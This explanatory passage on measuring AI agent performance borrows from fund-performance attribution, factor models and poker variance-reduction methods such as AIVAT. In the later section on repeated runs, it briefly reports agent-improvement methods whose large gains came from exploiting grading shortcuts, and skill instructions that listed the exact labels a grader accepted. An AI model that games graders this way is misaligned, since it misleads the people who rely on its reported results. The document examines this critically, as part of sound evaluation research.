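Oota and colleagues provide the closest equivalent to a fund's sector weights and returns. They built four programs, each of which plans differently: following a fixed plan, revising the plan after each step, dividing the task into subgoals for separate workers, or carrying out several plans and having a judge pick the best result. They ran every program on every task, so they knew each program's success rate whether or not the model would have chosen it. The table shows the results for one of their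 three models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) and software repair.

| | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Model's choice, ordinary loop | 0.480 | 0.360 |
| Model's choice, matching program | 0.721 | 0.415 |
| Average of the four programs | 0.737 | 0.402 |
| Best single program for all tasks | 0.918 | 0.442 |

On ALFWorld, switching from the ordinary loop to the matching programs adds 0.241, which is an execution effect. Always using the best program adds another 0.197, which is a planning effect. The model's own choices were about as good as picking a program at random, which would give the average in the third row.

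Part of the planning effect comes from extra attempts, since the best program on ALFWorld tries several plans and keeps the best result. Extra attempts also affect estimates of how much a perfect choice of program for each task would add. Picking whichever of the other three programs solved each ALFWorld task would give 0.898, but retrying the subgoal program three times gave 0.963.

Having a language model read and grade the ALFWorld plans was a poor substitute for running them, because its grades had a correlation of at most 0.18 with success on individual tasks.

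Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, kept the executor fixed and changed only which model wrote the plan. The executor was Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small coding model, running in Anthropic's Claude Code. It solved 42.8 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without a plan, 48.2 percent with its own plan, 49.2 percent with a plan by the much larger Qwen3-Coder-480B, and 57.8 percent with a plan by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Replacing the executor's own plan with Sonnet's added 9.6 percentage points.

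Those points measure more than a better choice of approach. The planner could explore the code for up to 500 turns before writing anything, so its plan could contain much of the diagnosis, which counts as execution in the repair example.

Plans by Claude Opus 4.5, a more capable model than Sonnet, led to lower scores than Sonnet's plans did, at 54.2 and 56.0 percent in two configurations. Thangarajah and colleagues suggest that Sonnet's plans suited the small executor better, which would be an interaction effect. But the gap is 2 to 4 points, and repeated runs of the same set-up on this benchmark can differ by that much. They also used only one executor in this comparison, so they could not check whether Opus's plans work better with a stronger one.

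Testing every pairing of planner and executor can check this. In *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026) tried all nine pairings of three models on 158 tasks on simulated websites. The planner wrote one plan at the start from the goal and a screenshot, and the executor then had up to 30 actions. They ran each task five times and repeated the whole experiment with four plan formats. The next table shows the effect of swapping in Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with using GPT-4.1-mini in both roles. The figures are extra successes out of 790 runs, reconstructed from the published percentages.

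| Plan format | Planning | Execution | Interaction | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered steps | +8 | +23 | −24 | +7 |
| Checklist | −3 | +19 | +7 | +23 |
| Pseudocode | +6 | +17 | −7 | +16 |
| Narrative | −6 | +2 | +18 | +14 |

Gemini is the better executor in every format, though only barely with narrative plans. The interaction effect is as large as the others, but its sign changes between formats. Each pairing's successes came from only 5 to 17 tasks, so the interaction may be mostly noise. Someone who tested only numbered steps might have concluded that Gemini works badly with its own plans.

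The 158 tasks were those that five models had failed in all 25 attempts without this kind of planning. Zambrano and colleagues credit planning with every later success, which goes too far because models with a 2 percent chance of solving a task on each attempt would still fail all 25 attempts 60 percent of the time.

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *PEAR* that a weak planner reduced performance more than a weak executor did, on 84 tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work. Their planner could change the plan throughout the run, after seeing the result of each piece of work, whereas the planner in the website experiment made all its decisions before the first action. The size of a planning effect depends on how much of the work the designers give the planner, so comparing it across systems can be misleading.

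### Having a skill and choosing to use it

The split between choosing and carrying out also applies to agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load when a task seems to call for them. A skill can fail because its content is poor or because the agent does not pick it. Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents*, describe a testing system called ACES that tries to tell these apart. It runs the same tasks with and without a skill and takes the difference in score, called the lift. In isolation mode, the tested skill is the only one available. In group mode, the agent also has other skills, with and without the tested one. The difference between the two lifts is the routing premium:

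routing premium = lift in a group − lift in isolation

Suppose a skill raises an agent's success rate from 0.5 to 0.8 whenever the agent uses it, and the agent always uses it when no other skill is available. The lift in isolation is 0.30. If the agent picks the skill only 60 percent of the time when it is offered in a group, and the other skills have no effect, the lift in the group is 0.18. The routing premium is 0.18 − 0.30 = −0.12, the drop in success rate caused by the agent's poor choices.

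Kevin and colleagues treat a premium near zero or below as a warning that the skill's name and description may not set it apart from the other skills. A negative premium can mean that, but one would also expect a premium of zero if the agent always picked the right skill and the others made no difference. ACES also records how often the agent opens the skill, which would help distinguish these cases.

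Across 947 paired cases covering 58 skills, the average lift was 0.213 on a score from 0 to 1. The score partly reflects whether the agent followed the skill's workflow, which an agent without the skill can hardly do. On the outcome measures alone, the lift was 0.180. Kevin and colleagues report no measured routing premiums, so this way of separating the effect of a skill's content from the effect of choosing that skill remains a proposal.

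The nearest evidence is a stress test of five skills. The lift stayed between 0.133 and 0.149 as the number of available skills rose from 1 to 20. With 50 skills available, the agents passed 55 percent of the time, compared with 72.5 percent with one. They also took five times as long, so poor choices may not be the only cause of the drop.

Bek and colleagues divided skills differently, into written instructions and the programs that do the calculations. They tested eight models on financial tasks, with 5,280 runs in each of four conditions.

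| | Without programs | With programs |
|---|---|---|
| Without instructions | 0.366 | 0.561 |
| With instructions | 0.422 | 0.528 |

Instructions alone add 0.056, programs alone add 0.195, and the interaction effect is −0.089. Instructions therefore help on their own but hurt when the agent already has the programs. The Shapley value would hide this difference, because it would give about 0.01 to instructions and 0.15 to programs. Bek and colleagues explain that agents had only 12 turns and used some of them to read the instructions. Agents with the instructions also had to call the programs in a more roundabout way, which may account for part of the loss.

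On the task of identifying a portfolio's risks, the instructions raised the score from 0.023 to 0.382, partly because they listed the exact labels that the grader accepted. When Bek and colleagues corrected this and two other grading problems, the gain from the full package on that task fell from 0.376 to 0.079 among the six models that ran without serious technical failures.

Comparisons like these also depend on what the two groups of agents share. In their main experiment, Bek and colleagues withheld the solvers from agents without the skill because giving both groups the solvers, they point out, would confound the measured effect of the skill. The solvers would raise both groups' scores, so the difference between the scores would leave out the solvers' contribution.

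In one task, agents in all four conditions could use the same program to search company filings. This tool was decisive, so their average scores for extracting standard figures from the filings stayed between 0.676 and 0.681. Swapping planners could also leave scores nearly unchanged if both planners gave their plans to a solver that could finish the task from either one.

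## Removing the effect of shared conditions with factor models

An agent can score well because it had easy tasks, good tools or a rising market. A factor model estimates how much of each result these shared conditions explain. The unexplained part is the residual, which fund analysts call alpha and often interpret as skill.

### How a factor regression works

Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, describe a fund's return in each month with this equation:

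R − R_f = α + b × market + s × size + h × value + m × momentum + e

- R − R_f = the fund's return above that of a risk-free Treasury bill
- market, size, value, momentum = the factor returns, which are the same for every fund: how much the whole market beat Treasury bills, small companies beat large ones, cheap shares beat expensive ones, and recent winners beat recent losers
- b, s, h, m = the fund's exposures, or how strongly its return moves with each factor
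- α = the average return that the factors leave unexplained
- e = the unexplained remainder in a single month, which averages zero

The analyst estimates the fund's exposures and alpha by fitting the equation to its monthly returns. The exposures describe a mix of passive portfolios that behaves like the fund. Alpha is what the fund earned beyond the return of that mix.

Suppose a fund beats Treasury bills by 12 percentage points in a year when the market beats them by 8 and small companies beat large ones by 3. If the fund's exposures are 1.1 to the market and 0.5 to size, the factors explain 1.1 × 8 + 0.5 × 3 = 10.3 points, and alpha is 1.7. An analyst who left out the size factor and kept the same market exposure would report an alpha of 3.2.

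Alpha therefore measures skill only if the factors cover every other condition that affected the return. Otherwise it also includes the effects of missing factors, costs and luck. Fama and French's alphas include trading costs even when they add fees back, because funds don't report them. They count managers as skilled only if their choices earn enough to cover those costs.

A factor model can also remove the effect of the agent's own decisions. A manager may buy small companies because she expects them to do well, and the regression then attributes her gain to a shared condition. The fund formulas would credit the same gain to allocation. Factor models are therefore best suited to conditions that the agent did not choose.

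### Luck and skill among fund managers

Fama and French studied 3,156 American funds over the 273 months from January 1984 to September 2006. As a group, the funds roughly matched the market before fees and trailed it by about 1 percent a year after fees. Skilled and unskilled managers could still be canceling each other out. But among thousands of funds, some will have a high alpha by luck alone, so Fama and French simulated a world without differences in skill:

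1. Subtract each fund's estimated alpha from its monthly returns, so that its true alpha is zero.
2. Draw 273 months at random from the record, allowing repeats, and use the same months for every fund.
3. Estimate each fund's alpha again and divide it by its standard error, which gives a t-statistic.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and compare the simulated t-statistics with the real ones.

This kind of resampling is called a bootstrap. Using the same months for every fund preserves the tendency of funds to do well or badly together.

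After fees, funds around the 90th percentile had beaten their benchmarks by more than 3.3 percent a year, but the t-statistic at that rank was higher in about 90 percent of the simulations. Returns before fees showed some evidence of both good and bad managers. The t-statistic at the 95th percentile was 2.04, compared with 1.68 in the average simulation, and at the 5th percentile it was −2.19, compared with −1.71.

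True alphas with a standard deviation of about 1.25 percent a year fit these results best. Each fund's estimated alpha had an average standard error of 3.4 percent, so only about 12 percent of the variance in measured alpha reflects real differences between funds (1.25² / (1.25² + 3.4²) = 0.12). A fund with a measured alpha of 5 percent a year would have an expected true alpha of 0.6 percent.

*Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (Harvey and Liu, 2022) showed that this bootstrap can miss real skill. A fund with a short record sometimes gets even fewer months in a random draw, which produces extreme t-statistics that make real success look ordinary. An older bootstrap, which Robert Kosowski and colleagues published in 2006, finds outperforming funds too often when none exist. With corrected methods, Harvey and Liu found evidence of skill that falls between the results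 of the two bootstraps. *The fair reward problem* (Sornette, Wheatley and Cauwels, 2019) cites another estimate that 75.4 percent of funds had just enough skill to cover their costs, 24 percent had too little, and 0.6 percent had more than enough.

### Whether measured skill lasts

A simpler test is whether funds that performed well continue to do so. According to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025*, 29 percent of the large-company funds in the top quarter in 2023 stayed there for the next two years, compared with the 6.25 percent expected by chance. In the previous year's report, the share that stayed was zero.

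Over longer periods, the results are much closer to chance. Advisor Perspectives' *S&P Persistence Scorecard Reveals Universal Struggles for Active Strategies* (2026) reports that 0.46 percent of the American stock funds in the top quarter in 2021 stayed there through 2025. If ranks were random each year, the expected figure would be 0.39 percent.

These rankings do not adjust for factors. When one kind of share does well for three years, the funds that hold it can stay on top together even if their managers have no skill in choosing companies. A fund's failure to stay on top is also weak evidence against skill. Fama and French point out that ranking funds by a short record ranks them largely by noise, so the "winners" may include few of the skilled managers.

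The length of record needed depends on the information ratio (IR), which is a fund's average yearly return above its benchmark divided by the standard deviation of that yearly difference. Over T years, the standard error of the average is the standard deviation divided by √T, so:

t = IR × √T

Firstlinks, an Australian investment publication, explains the same relationship with two examples. A manager with no skill has a 17 percent chance of reaching an information ratio of 1 over one year. A manager with a ratio of 0.5 needs 16 years to reach a t-statistic of 2, the usual threshold for ruling out chance.

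Tests of trading agents on past prices often cover far less time. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025) reexamines the trading agent FinCon over the eight months its developers had reported on. An agent needs an information ratio of about 2.4 to reach t = 2 in eight months. The paper also introduces FINSABER, a program that tests language-model and rule-based strategies over rolling windows.

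### A factor model for trading agents

In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied a factor model to ten language models trading Chinese shares. In their benchmark, KTD-FIN, each language model began with a simulated 1 million yuan and traded for 548 days, from January 2024 to April 2026. Each day, before submitting its orders, it could use six tools to look up prices and related statistics for companies in the CSI300, an index of 300 large Chinese stocks. The simulator charged 0.05 percent on purchases and 0.15 percent on sales.

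A language model may have learned in training which shares rose during the test period. The resulting profits would count as alpha because no market factor explains them. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which trading agents' Sharpe ratios (return divided by volatility) fell by 51 to 62 percent in periods after the models' training data ended.

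Zhu and colleagues therefore replaced company codes and dates with labels such as "asset_0042" and a day number. To test the masking, they asked the same ten models to identify 200 samples. No model named the right company on its first guess more than 3.0 percent of the time. At most 1.5 percent of answers had both the right company among five guesses and a date within seven trading days of the correct one. Dates alone were easier to identify. GLM-5.1 came within seven trading days 16 percent of the time, compared with 1.9 percent for random guessing. It also had the second-worst alpha, so any knowledge of the dates did not prevent poor trading results.

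Masking can also change how a model trades. In a separate test over ten shorter periods, Claude Opus 4.7's yearly turnover rose from 21 to 74 times the value of its portfolio when names and dates were masked.

The factor model uses a separate regression for each day, across all the stocks:

return of a stock = common return + Σ (the stock's exposure to a style × that style's return) + the stock's residual

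The nine styles include momentum, volatility and how hard a share is to trade. Fama and French start with known factor returns and estimate the exposures. Here, the exposures come from earlier prices, and the regression estimates the factor returns. Weighting each term by the agent's holdings splits its return into a common part, a style part and selection alpha. The figures below are percentages, except for turnover, which is the value of all purchases and sales in a year divided by the portfolio's value.

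| Model | Total return | Common | Style | Selection alpha | Sum of parts | Turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8 | 35.0 | 16.6 | +0.2 | 51.8 | 32 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.3 | 41.8 | 29.2 | −0.7 | 70.3 | 32 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | 61.0 | 42.5 | 15.5 | −4.7 | 53.3 | 14 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.3 | 29.6 | 26.4 | −7.4 | 48.6 | 44 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 21.9 | 29.5 | 17.5 | −13.7 | 33.3 | 25 |
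| GPT-5.5 | 61.3 | 40.0 | 11.8 | −14.9 | 36.9 | 14 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 8.3 | 38.3 | 23.6 | −38.5 | 23.4 | 101 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.4 | 38.5 | 23.1 | −43.0 | 18.6 | 73 |
| GLM-5.1 | −3.6 | 39.5 | 27.5 | −61.9 | 5.1 | 100 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −24.2 | 32.1 | 22.0 | −77.8 | −23.7 | 85 |

The index returned 36.9 percent, and five of the ten models beat it. Only Claude Opus 4.7 had a selection alpha above zero. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models' returns came largely from passive exposure to the market and to investment styles, and they found little evidence of skill in picking stocks.

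That is a fair description of how the models made money, but it does not explain why some made more than others. Selection alpha varies by 78 points between models, compared with 17 for the style part and 13 for the common part.

#### Two measures of total return

Zhu and colleagues also say that the ranking by alpha differs sharply from the ranking by total return. Claude Opus 4.7 rises from fourth to first, and GPT-5.5 drops from second to sixth. But the bottom four models are in the same order in both rankings, and part of GPT-5.5's drop comes from a difference in how the two tables measure returns.

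The total returns come from a leaderboard that compounds each run's daily results and reports the median of several runs with different random seeds. The attribution adds up the daily contributions without compounding and averages them over the runs. One can roughly convert a compounded return into a summed one by estimating the portfolio's volatility from its Sharpe ratio. For Qwen3.6-Plus, this turns 85.3 percent into about 71 percent, close to the 70.3 in the table.

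The conversion gives about 55 for GPT-5.5, far above the 36.9 in the table. One very bad run could explain the gap, since it would lower an average but hardly affect a median. GPT-5.5 ranks only fifth by the sum of its parts, and every model's rank by alpha is within two places of its rank by that sum.

#### How much is chance

Of the ten language models, Qwen3.6-Plus had the highest information ratio relative to the index, at 0.48. The test lasted 548 trading days, or about 2.2 years, so the t-statistic is 0.48 × √2.2, or about 0.7. A trader with no skill would do at least this well about a quarter of the time. At the same ratio, reaching t = 2 would take more than 17 years.

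More runs with different seeds would show how much the model's own randomness matters, but every run covers the same stretch of market history. Zhu and colleagues give no standard errors for the alphas, so the 0.9-point gap between the top two models is not reliable evidence that one picks stocks better than the other. The very low alphas might be statistically significant, since the factor model removes much of the market noise, but checking this requires the day-to-day variation in each model's alpha.

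#### Trading costs in the residual

The four models with the worst alphas also have the highest turnover. At an average cost of 0.1 percent per trade, their turnover implies costs of 16 to 22 percentage points over the whole period.

The parts add up to a total that appears to include these costs, even though the published formula for selection alpha contains only stock returns and would leave them out. The leaderboard's after-cost returns, converted into summed returns, are about 25 percent for Gemini, 14 for DeepSeek, 7 for GLM and −20 for Kimi. The sums in the table are close to these figures, and without costs they should be 16 to 22 points higher. The common and style parts contain no costs, so the costs are probably in the residual.

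If so, adding them back makes selection alpha positive for three models: about +7 for Claude Opus 4.7, +6 for Qwen3.6-Plus and +2 for MiniMax-M2.7. The bottom four would still have the lowest alphas, from about −17 for Gemini to −59 for Kimi, so costs account for only part of their losses. Trading too much is a mistake and should count against an agent, but a developer would fix it differently from poor stock selection.

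### Factors in ordinary agent tasks

For most agent tasks, which have no market, an evaluator can use other shared conditions as factors: the difficulty of the task, the available tools, the model and the scaffold (the program that manages the model's context and carries out its tool calls). The random seed accounts for differences between otherwise identical runs.

In the repair example, the success rates of 0.65 and 0.48 are a fair comparison only if both agents faced the same mix of faults. Suppose instead that the agent happened to get more easy ones:

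| | Share of easy faults | Success on easy faults | Success on hard faults | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Reference agent | 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.48 |

The agent is now worse on both kinds of fault but still leads by 0.17 overall. The reference agent would have succeeded 0.8 × 0.78 + 0.2 × 0.28 = 68 percent of the time with the agent's mix of faults. Difficulty therefore contributes +0.20 to the gap, leaving a residual of −0.03. An evaluator who did not record difficulty would attribute the whole +0.17 to skill.

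The simplest solution is to give both agents the same tasks. If that isn't possible, the evaluator can estimate each task's difficulty from how other agents did on it.

Some factors are partly the agent's own choice. A search tool that every agent must use is a shared condition, but if an agent can choose between tools, removing the effect of the tool also removes part of the effect of the agent's planning.

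#### Separating the model from its scaffold

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how much such factors contribute to the scores on agent leaderboards. Their main data set covers about 30,000 runs on nine benchmarks, with 54 models and 13 scaffolds. They split the variation in results into variance components, one for each factor and each combination of factors. From these they calculated how reliably a benchmark ranks models:

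reliability = M / (M + MT / n_T + MS / n_S + E / (n_T × n_S))

- M = the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds
- MT = the variance from some models suiting certain tasks
- MS = the variance from some models suiting certain scaffolds
- E = the remaining variance, including chance
- n_T, n_S = the number of tasks and of scaffolds

A reliability of 1 means that the differences in score come entirely from lasting differences between models. The 12 percent figure for funds is the same kind of ratio.

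Adding more tasks may not help, because it does not shrink the MS term in the formula. Suppose M, MT and MS are each 1 and E is 3.3. With 100 tasks and two scaffolds, reliability is 0.66, and adding any number of tasks raises it to at most 0.67. Keeping the 100 tasks but using six scaffolds raises it to 0.85.

On the nine real benchmarks, the reliability of model rankings ranged from 0.148 to 0.841, and adding any number of similar tasks would raise it by at most 0.10. Rankings of fixed model-scaffold pairs were much more reliable, at 0.935 to 0.994. A leaderboard can therefore be a good guide to which complete system to use even when it is a poor guide to which model is better. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise the reliability of the model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75.

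*Agent psychometrics* (2026) also splits an agent's ability into a part for the model and a part for the scaffold. On a set of command-line tasks, the model part correlated at 0.974 with results from a single fixed scaffold. But each model had run on only about three scaffolds on average, including the fixed one, so there was little data for separating the two parts.

#### Measuring chance with repeated runs

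Hardy and colleagues had few repeated runs of the same model and scaffold on the same task, so they could not separate chance from cases where a particular model works well with a particular scaffold on a particular task. A small experiment in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) shows how much scores can vary by chance. Changing only the scaffold moved one model's success rate on 15 customer-service tasks by as much as 0.267, or four tasks, but repeating one combination with identical settings also moved its score from 0.733 to 0.867, or two tasks.

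Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, used many repeated runs to measure two kinds of chance separately. They studied methods that improve an agent automatically by rewriting its prompts, skills, memory or scaffold and keeping the versions that score higher. Running a method twice produces two different agents, and testing one of those agents twice produces two different scores:

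variance of a score = variance between the agents a method produces + variance between tests of the same agent

They ran the methods 1,030 times in total and tested most of the resulting agents 8 or 16 times. In nine earlier papers, a new method typically beat its strongest competitor by 3.4 percentage points. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, a single result typically had a standard deviation of about 4.1 points from the two sources combined. The number of runs per method needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real 3.4-point lead is:

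2 × (2.8 / 3.4)² × 4.1² ≈ 23

The 2.8 comes from the usual 5 percent significance threshold and the 80 percent chance of detection. With one run per method, the best of four methods ranked first only 33 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for a random guess.

But repeated runs cannot reveal a missing factor. Zeng and colleagues found some gains of 10 to 40 points, far too large to be due to chance. Many of these came from shortcuts in grading, such as a grader that accepted answers in only one format. Adding one sentence to the original agent's instructions reproduced a median of 90 percent of the gain. When they repaired the grading and rescored the same agents, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

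## Separating decisions from chance within a run

Factor models remove the effect of conditions that many runs share. They can't show that the agent in the repair run was lucky to get a useful error message, because that luck was specific to one run. To separate that luck from the agent's decisions, an evaluator can track the value through the run and record what changed it at each step.

### The skill-and-luck identity

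At each step, the agent acts and then the environment responds. If action aₜ takes the run from situation sₜ to situation sₜ₊₁, the value changes by

V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) = [Q(sₜ,aₜ) − V(sₜ)] + [V(sₜ₊₁) − Q(sₜ,aₜ)]

The first bracket is the decision effect and the second is the chance effect. When the evaluator adds up these changes over the whole run, every value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The last value is the final score, because nothing is uncertain any more. Therefore:

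final score = V(s₀) + sum of decision effects + sum of chance effects

Pan and Schölkopf derive this identity by treating the second bracket as the decision effect of "nature". Nature's situation is the pair (sₜ,aₜ), its move is the next situation, and its policy is the environment's fixed probabilities. Its effects therefore average to zero at every step, as an agent's do when scored against its own policy. If the same action in the same situation always leads to the same next situation, every chance effect is zero.

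The table follows the repair run twice, first with the agent's own values and then with the reference agent's.

| Event | Agent's value | Effect | Reference agent's value | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.65 | | 0.48 | |
| Agent guesses a patch (decision) | 0.30 | −0.35 | 0.40 | −0.08 |
| Error message appears (chance) | 0.70 | +0.40 | 0.80 | +0.40 |
| Agent makes a careful fix (decision) | 0.90 | +0.20 | 0.90 | +0.10 |
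| Fix works (chance) | 1 | +0.10 | 1 | +0.10 |

- Agent's values: 0.65 − 0.35 + 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 1
- Reference agent's values: 0.48 − 0.08 + 0.40 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 1

The run succeeded although its decisions sum to −0.15 by the agent's own standard. Chance contributed +0.50. The same decisions sum to +0.02 by the reference agent's standard. Guessing lowers this sum much less, and the careful fix raises it less because the reference agent usually makes one anyway.

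The sum of the decision effects still depends partly on luck, because luck determines which decisions the agent gets to make. The agent earned +0.20 for the careful fix only because the message appeared, which happens 20 percent of the time. If the agent always guessed first and made a careful fix whenever the message appeared, its decision effects would sum to −0.35 + 0.2 × 0.20 = −0.31 on average, about twice the loss recorded in this run.

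### How the identity divides planning and execution

The identity scores decisions in the order the agent made them, so the interaction effect is credited to the later decisions. Measured against the reference agent, the agent's openings are worth 0.06 on average, which equals the planning effect from the fund formulas. The later decisions are worth 0.7 × (0.8 − 0.6) + 0.3 × (0.3 − 0.4) = 0.11, which is the sum of the execution effect of 0.02 and the interaction effect of 0.09.

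This holds for any two agents. In the fund notation, wᵢ and Wᵢ are now the shares of runs in which the agent and the reference agent choose approach *i*, and Rᵢ and Bᵢ are their success rates with it:

- average effect of the opening = Σ wᵢ × (Bᵢ − B) = Σ (wᵢ − Wᵢ) × Bᵢ = planning
- average effect of later decisions = Σ wᵢ × (Rᵢ − Bᵢ) = execution + interaction

The interaction counts toward the later decisions because the evaluator scores them in the situations the agent's own openings led to. The agent diagnoses 70 percent of the time, so its advantage at diagnosing gets a weight of 0.7. The execution effect alone would use the reference agent's weight of 0.4.

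The result reverses if the evaluator scores the reference agent's runs using the agent's values. The reference agent's openings are then worth 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × (−0.35) = −0.15, and its later decisions −0.02. Planning accounts for 0.15 of the gap and execution for 0.02, so the interaction is now counted under planning. An evaluator who reports effects in time order should therefore state whose runs were scored.

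### Removing luck from poker results

Poker researchers developed the same accounting to rate players from fewer hands. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes a match in which the program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days. Claudico lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand). Professionals consider that a huge margin, yet the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

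An older way to control for luck in card games is to deal the same cards twice and swap the players' seats the second time. The equivalent for AI agents is to run two agents with the same random seed. But this stops working once the agents act differently, because they then face different situations.

Zinkevich and colleagues instead correct each result for the random events whose probabilities are known:

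corrected score = score − Σ [value after what happened − average value over what could have happened]

The sum runs over the random events, and the average weights each possible outcome by its probability. The values can come from any guess about how well a player is doing, and the correction will still average zero, because outcomes occur with the same probabilities that the average uses. So the corrected score has the same long-run average as the raw score.

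The repair runs that begin with a guess have a true success rate of 0.30, and the message appears 20 percent of the time. The table shows the results when the evaluator corrects for the message using different values.

| Assumed value with message | Assumed value without | Average corrected score | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | No correction | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 0.7 (correct) | 0.2 (correct) | 0.30 | 0.17 |
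| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

Bad values can increase the variance without shifting the average, but wrong probabilities shift the average. For example, if the evaluator uses the correct values but a probability of one half for the message appearing, the average corrected score is 0.45 instead of 0.30, and more runs will not fix the error.

Zinkevich and colleagues also proved that every unbiased estimator can be written in this form, and that the one that uses the true values has the lowest variance.

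#### DIVAT

DIVAT, the later of the two tools by Billings and Kan described above, was the first poker tool of this kind. Its values assume that both players follow its non-bluffing reference strategy. In the hand where Alfred's pair of kings lost to Betty's last card, Alfred lost 11 small bets (the fixed bet size in the first two rounds). DIVAT scores his decisions at +1.19 small bets relative to Betty's. Most of this advantage comes from a successful trap in the second round and from a call by Betty in the third that cost her more than folding would have. The last card cut Alfred's expected winnings by 12.7 small bets.

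Billings and Kan tested DIVAT on a match between a program that always called and one that always raised. Neither ever folded, so both had an expected profit of zero. After 100,000 hands, one was ahead by 0.026 small bets per hand, which looked like a steady lead. DIVAT estimated the difference at 0.0009 small bets per hand, with a variance 5.5 times lower than that of the winnings.

Zinkevich and colleagues found that, in a match between an expert and a program, measuring performance by winnings took 7.2 times as many hands as DIVAT to reach the same accuracy. After 500 hands, the p-value for the expert's lead was 0.23 in a test based on winnings and below 0.0001 in one based on DIVAT.

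#### MIVAT

DIVAT depends on a betting rule that experts wrote for one kind of two-player poker. *Learning a Value Analysis Tool For Agent Evaluation* (White and Bowling, 2009) introduced MIVAT, which learns the values of situations from past hands. MIVAT describes a situation by features, such as the strength of each player's cards multiplied by the size of the pot, and chooses the feature weights that minimize the variance of the corrected scores.

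White and Bowling trained MIVAT on 450,000 hands and tested it on 50,000 others. In the game DIVAT was designed for, MIVAT reduced the standard deviation from 5.67 to 2.39, nearly matching DIVAT's 2.24. In two-player no-limit poker, where players choose how much to bet and no tool like DIVAT existed, MIVAT reduced the standard deviation from 42.3 to 32.4, so the same precision requires 41 percent fewer hands.

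#### AIVAT

MIVAT corrects for the cards but not for the players' random choices. Good poker players have to randomize, since an opponent could exploit a predictable style. Burch and colleagues' AIVAT therefore also treats a player's choices as chance events if their probabilities are known. It also averages over the private cards that this player could have held, because the opponent can't see them and would have acted the same way whatever they were.

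Burch and colleagues compared the methods on a million hands of two-player no-limit poker, in which a program played against itself.

| Method | Standard deviation (chips) | Hands needed, relative to raw winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Raw winnings | 25.96 | 100% |
| MIVAT | 21.29 | 67% |
| MIVAT, averaged over private cards | 16.07 | 38% |
| AIVAT | 8.10 | 10% |

The saving was about tenfold even though the values came from a heavily simplified version of the game. In a toy version of poker where the values were nearly perfect, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by 99.8 percent.

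AIVAT achieves this by discarding information an evaluator would need to explain a run. In the repair example, correcting only for the environment changes the run's score from 1 to 0.50, which is the starting value of 0.65 plus the decisions' total value of −0.15. Correcting for the agent's own choices as well gives 0.65. Every other run would also get 0.65, so a single run would be enough to rate the agent, but an evaluator couldn't tell from the corrected scores which decisions mattered.

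#### The Pluribus result

AIVAT is best known for its use in evaluating Pluribus, a program that played 10,000 hands of six-player poker against professionals. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, compare three estimates of Pluribus's win rate, in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Estimate | Win rate | Standard error |
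|---|---|---|
| Raw winnings | −70 | 88 |
| MIVAT | −98 | 85 |
| AIVAT | +48 | 25 |

Pluribus lost chips overall, but AIVAT's estimate of its win rate was positive, at +48. These results are compatible because the raw result has such a large standard error that a true win rate of +48 could easily produce it. AIVAT's estimate is 1.9 standard errors above zero, which is significant at the 5 percent level in a one-sided test of whether Pluribus wins, but narrowly misses the two-sided threshold of 1.96.

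The gain in precision came mainly from knowing how likely Pluribus was to choose each action, which its developers could look up. Correcting for the cards alone barely helped. Without the action probabilities, the developers would have needed about 12 times as many hands for the same precision.

### Values tuned on the results

The proof that the average stays unbiased whatever values are used assumes that the evaluator chose those values without looking at the results. Kim and Sandholm showed what can happen otherwise by giving each situation in the published Pluribus hands its own adjustable value.

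First they adjusted these numbers to minimize the variance of the corrected scores. All 14 players then appeared to win more than 2,000 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with standard errors between 25 and 113. The players can't all win, because one player's gain is another's loss, and poker players consider even a rate of 100 immense.

Next they adjusted the values to push one player's t-statistic as high or as low as possible. Ten rounds of adjustment were enough to make every player a significant winner under one set of values and a significant loser under another. Pluribus reached t-statistics of 93 and −95. The least extreme result for any player was above 19 in absolute value.

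Suppose the message appeared by chance in four of ten repair runs that began with a guess, when two were expected. If *d* is the assumed difference in value between having the message and not having it, the correction lowers the average score by 0.2 × *d*. An evaluator who fixed *d* beforehand has corrected for the two extra messages, as intended. But one who picks *d* after counting the messages can lower the success rate by 20 percentage points by setting *d* to 1, or raise it by the same amount by setting *d* to −1.

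Kim and Sandholm's remedy is to fix the values before seeing the evaluation data. They know of no published use of AIVAT that broke this rule, and they say the Pluribus result was correct. An evaluator of AI agents could accidentally break the rule, for instance by adjusting a model that predicts success until its output for the evaluated runs looks sensible.

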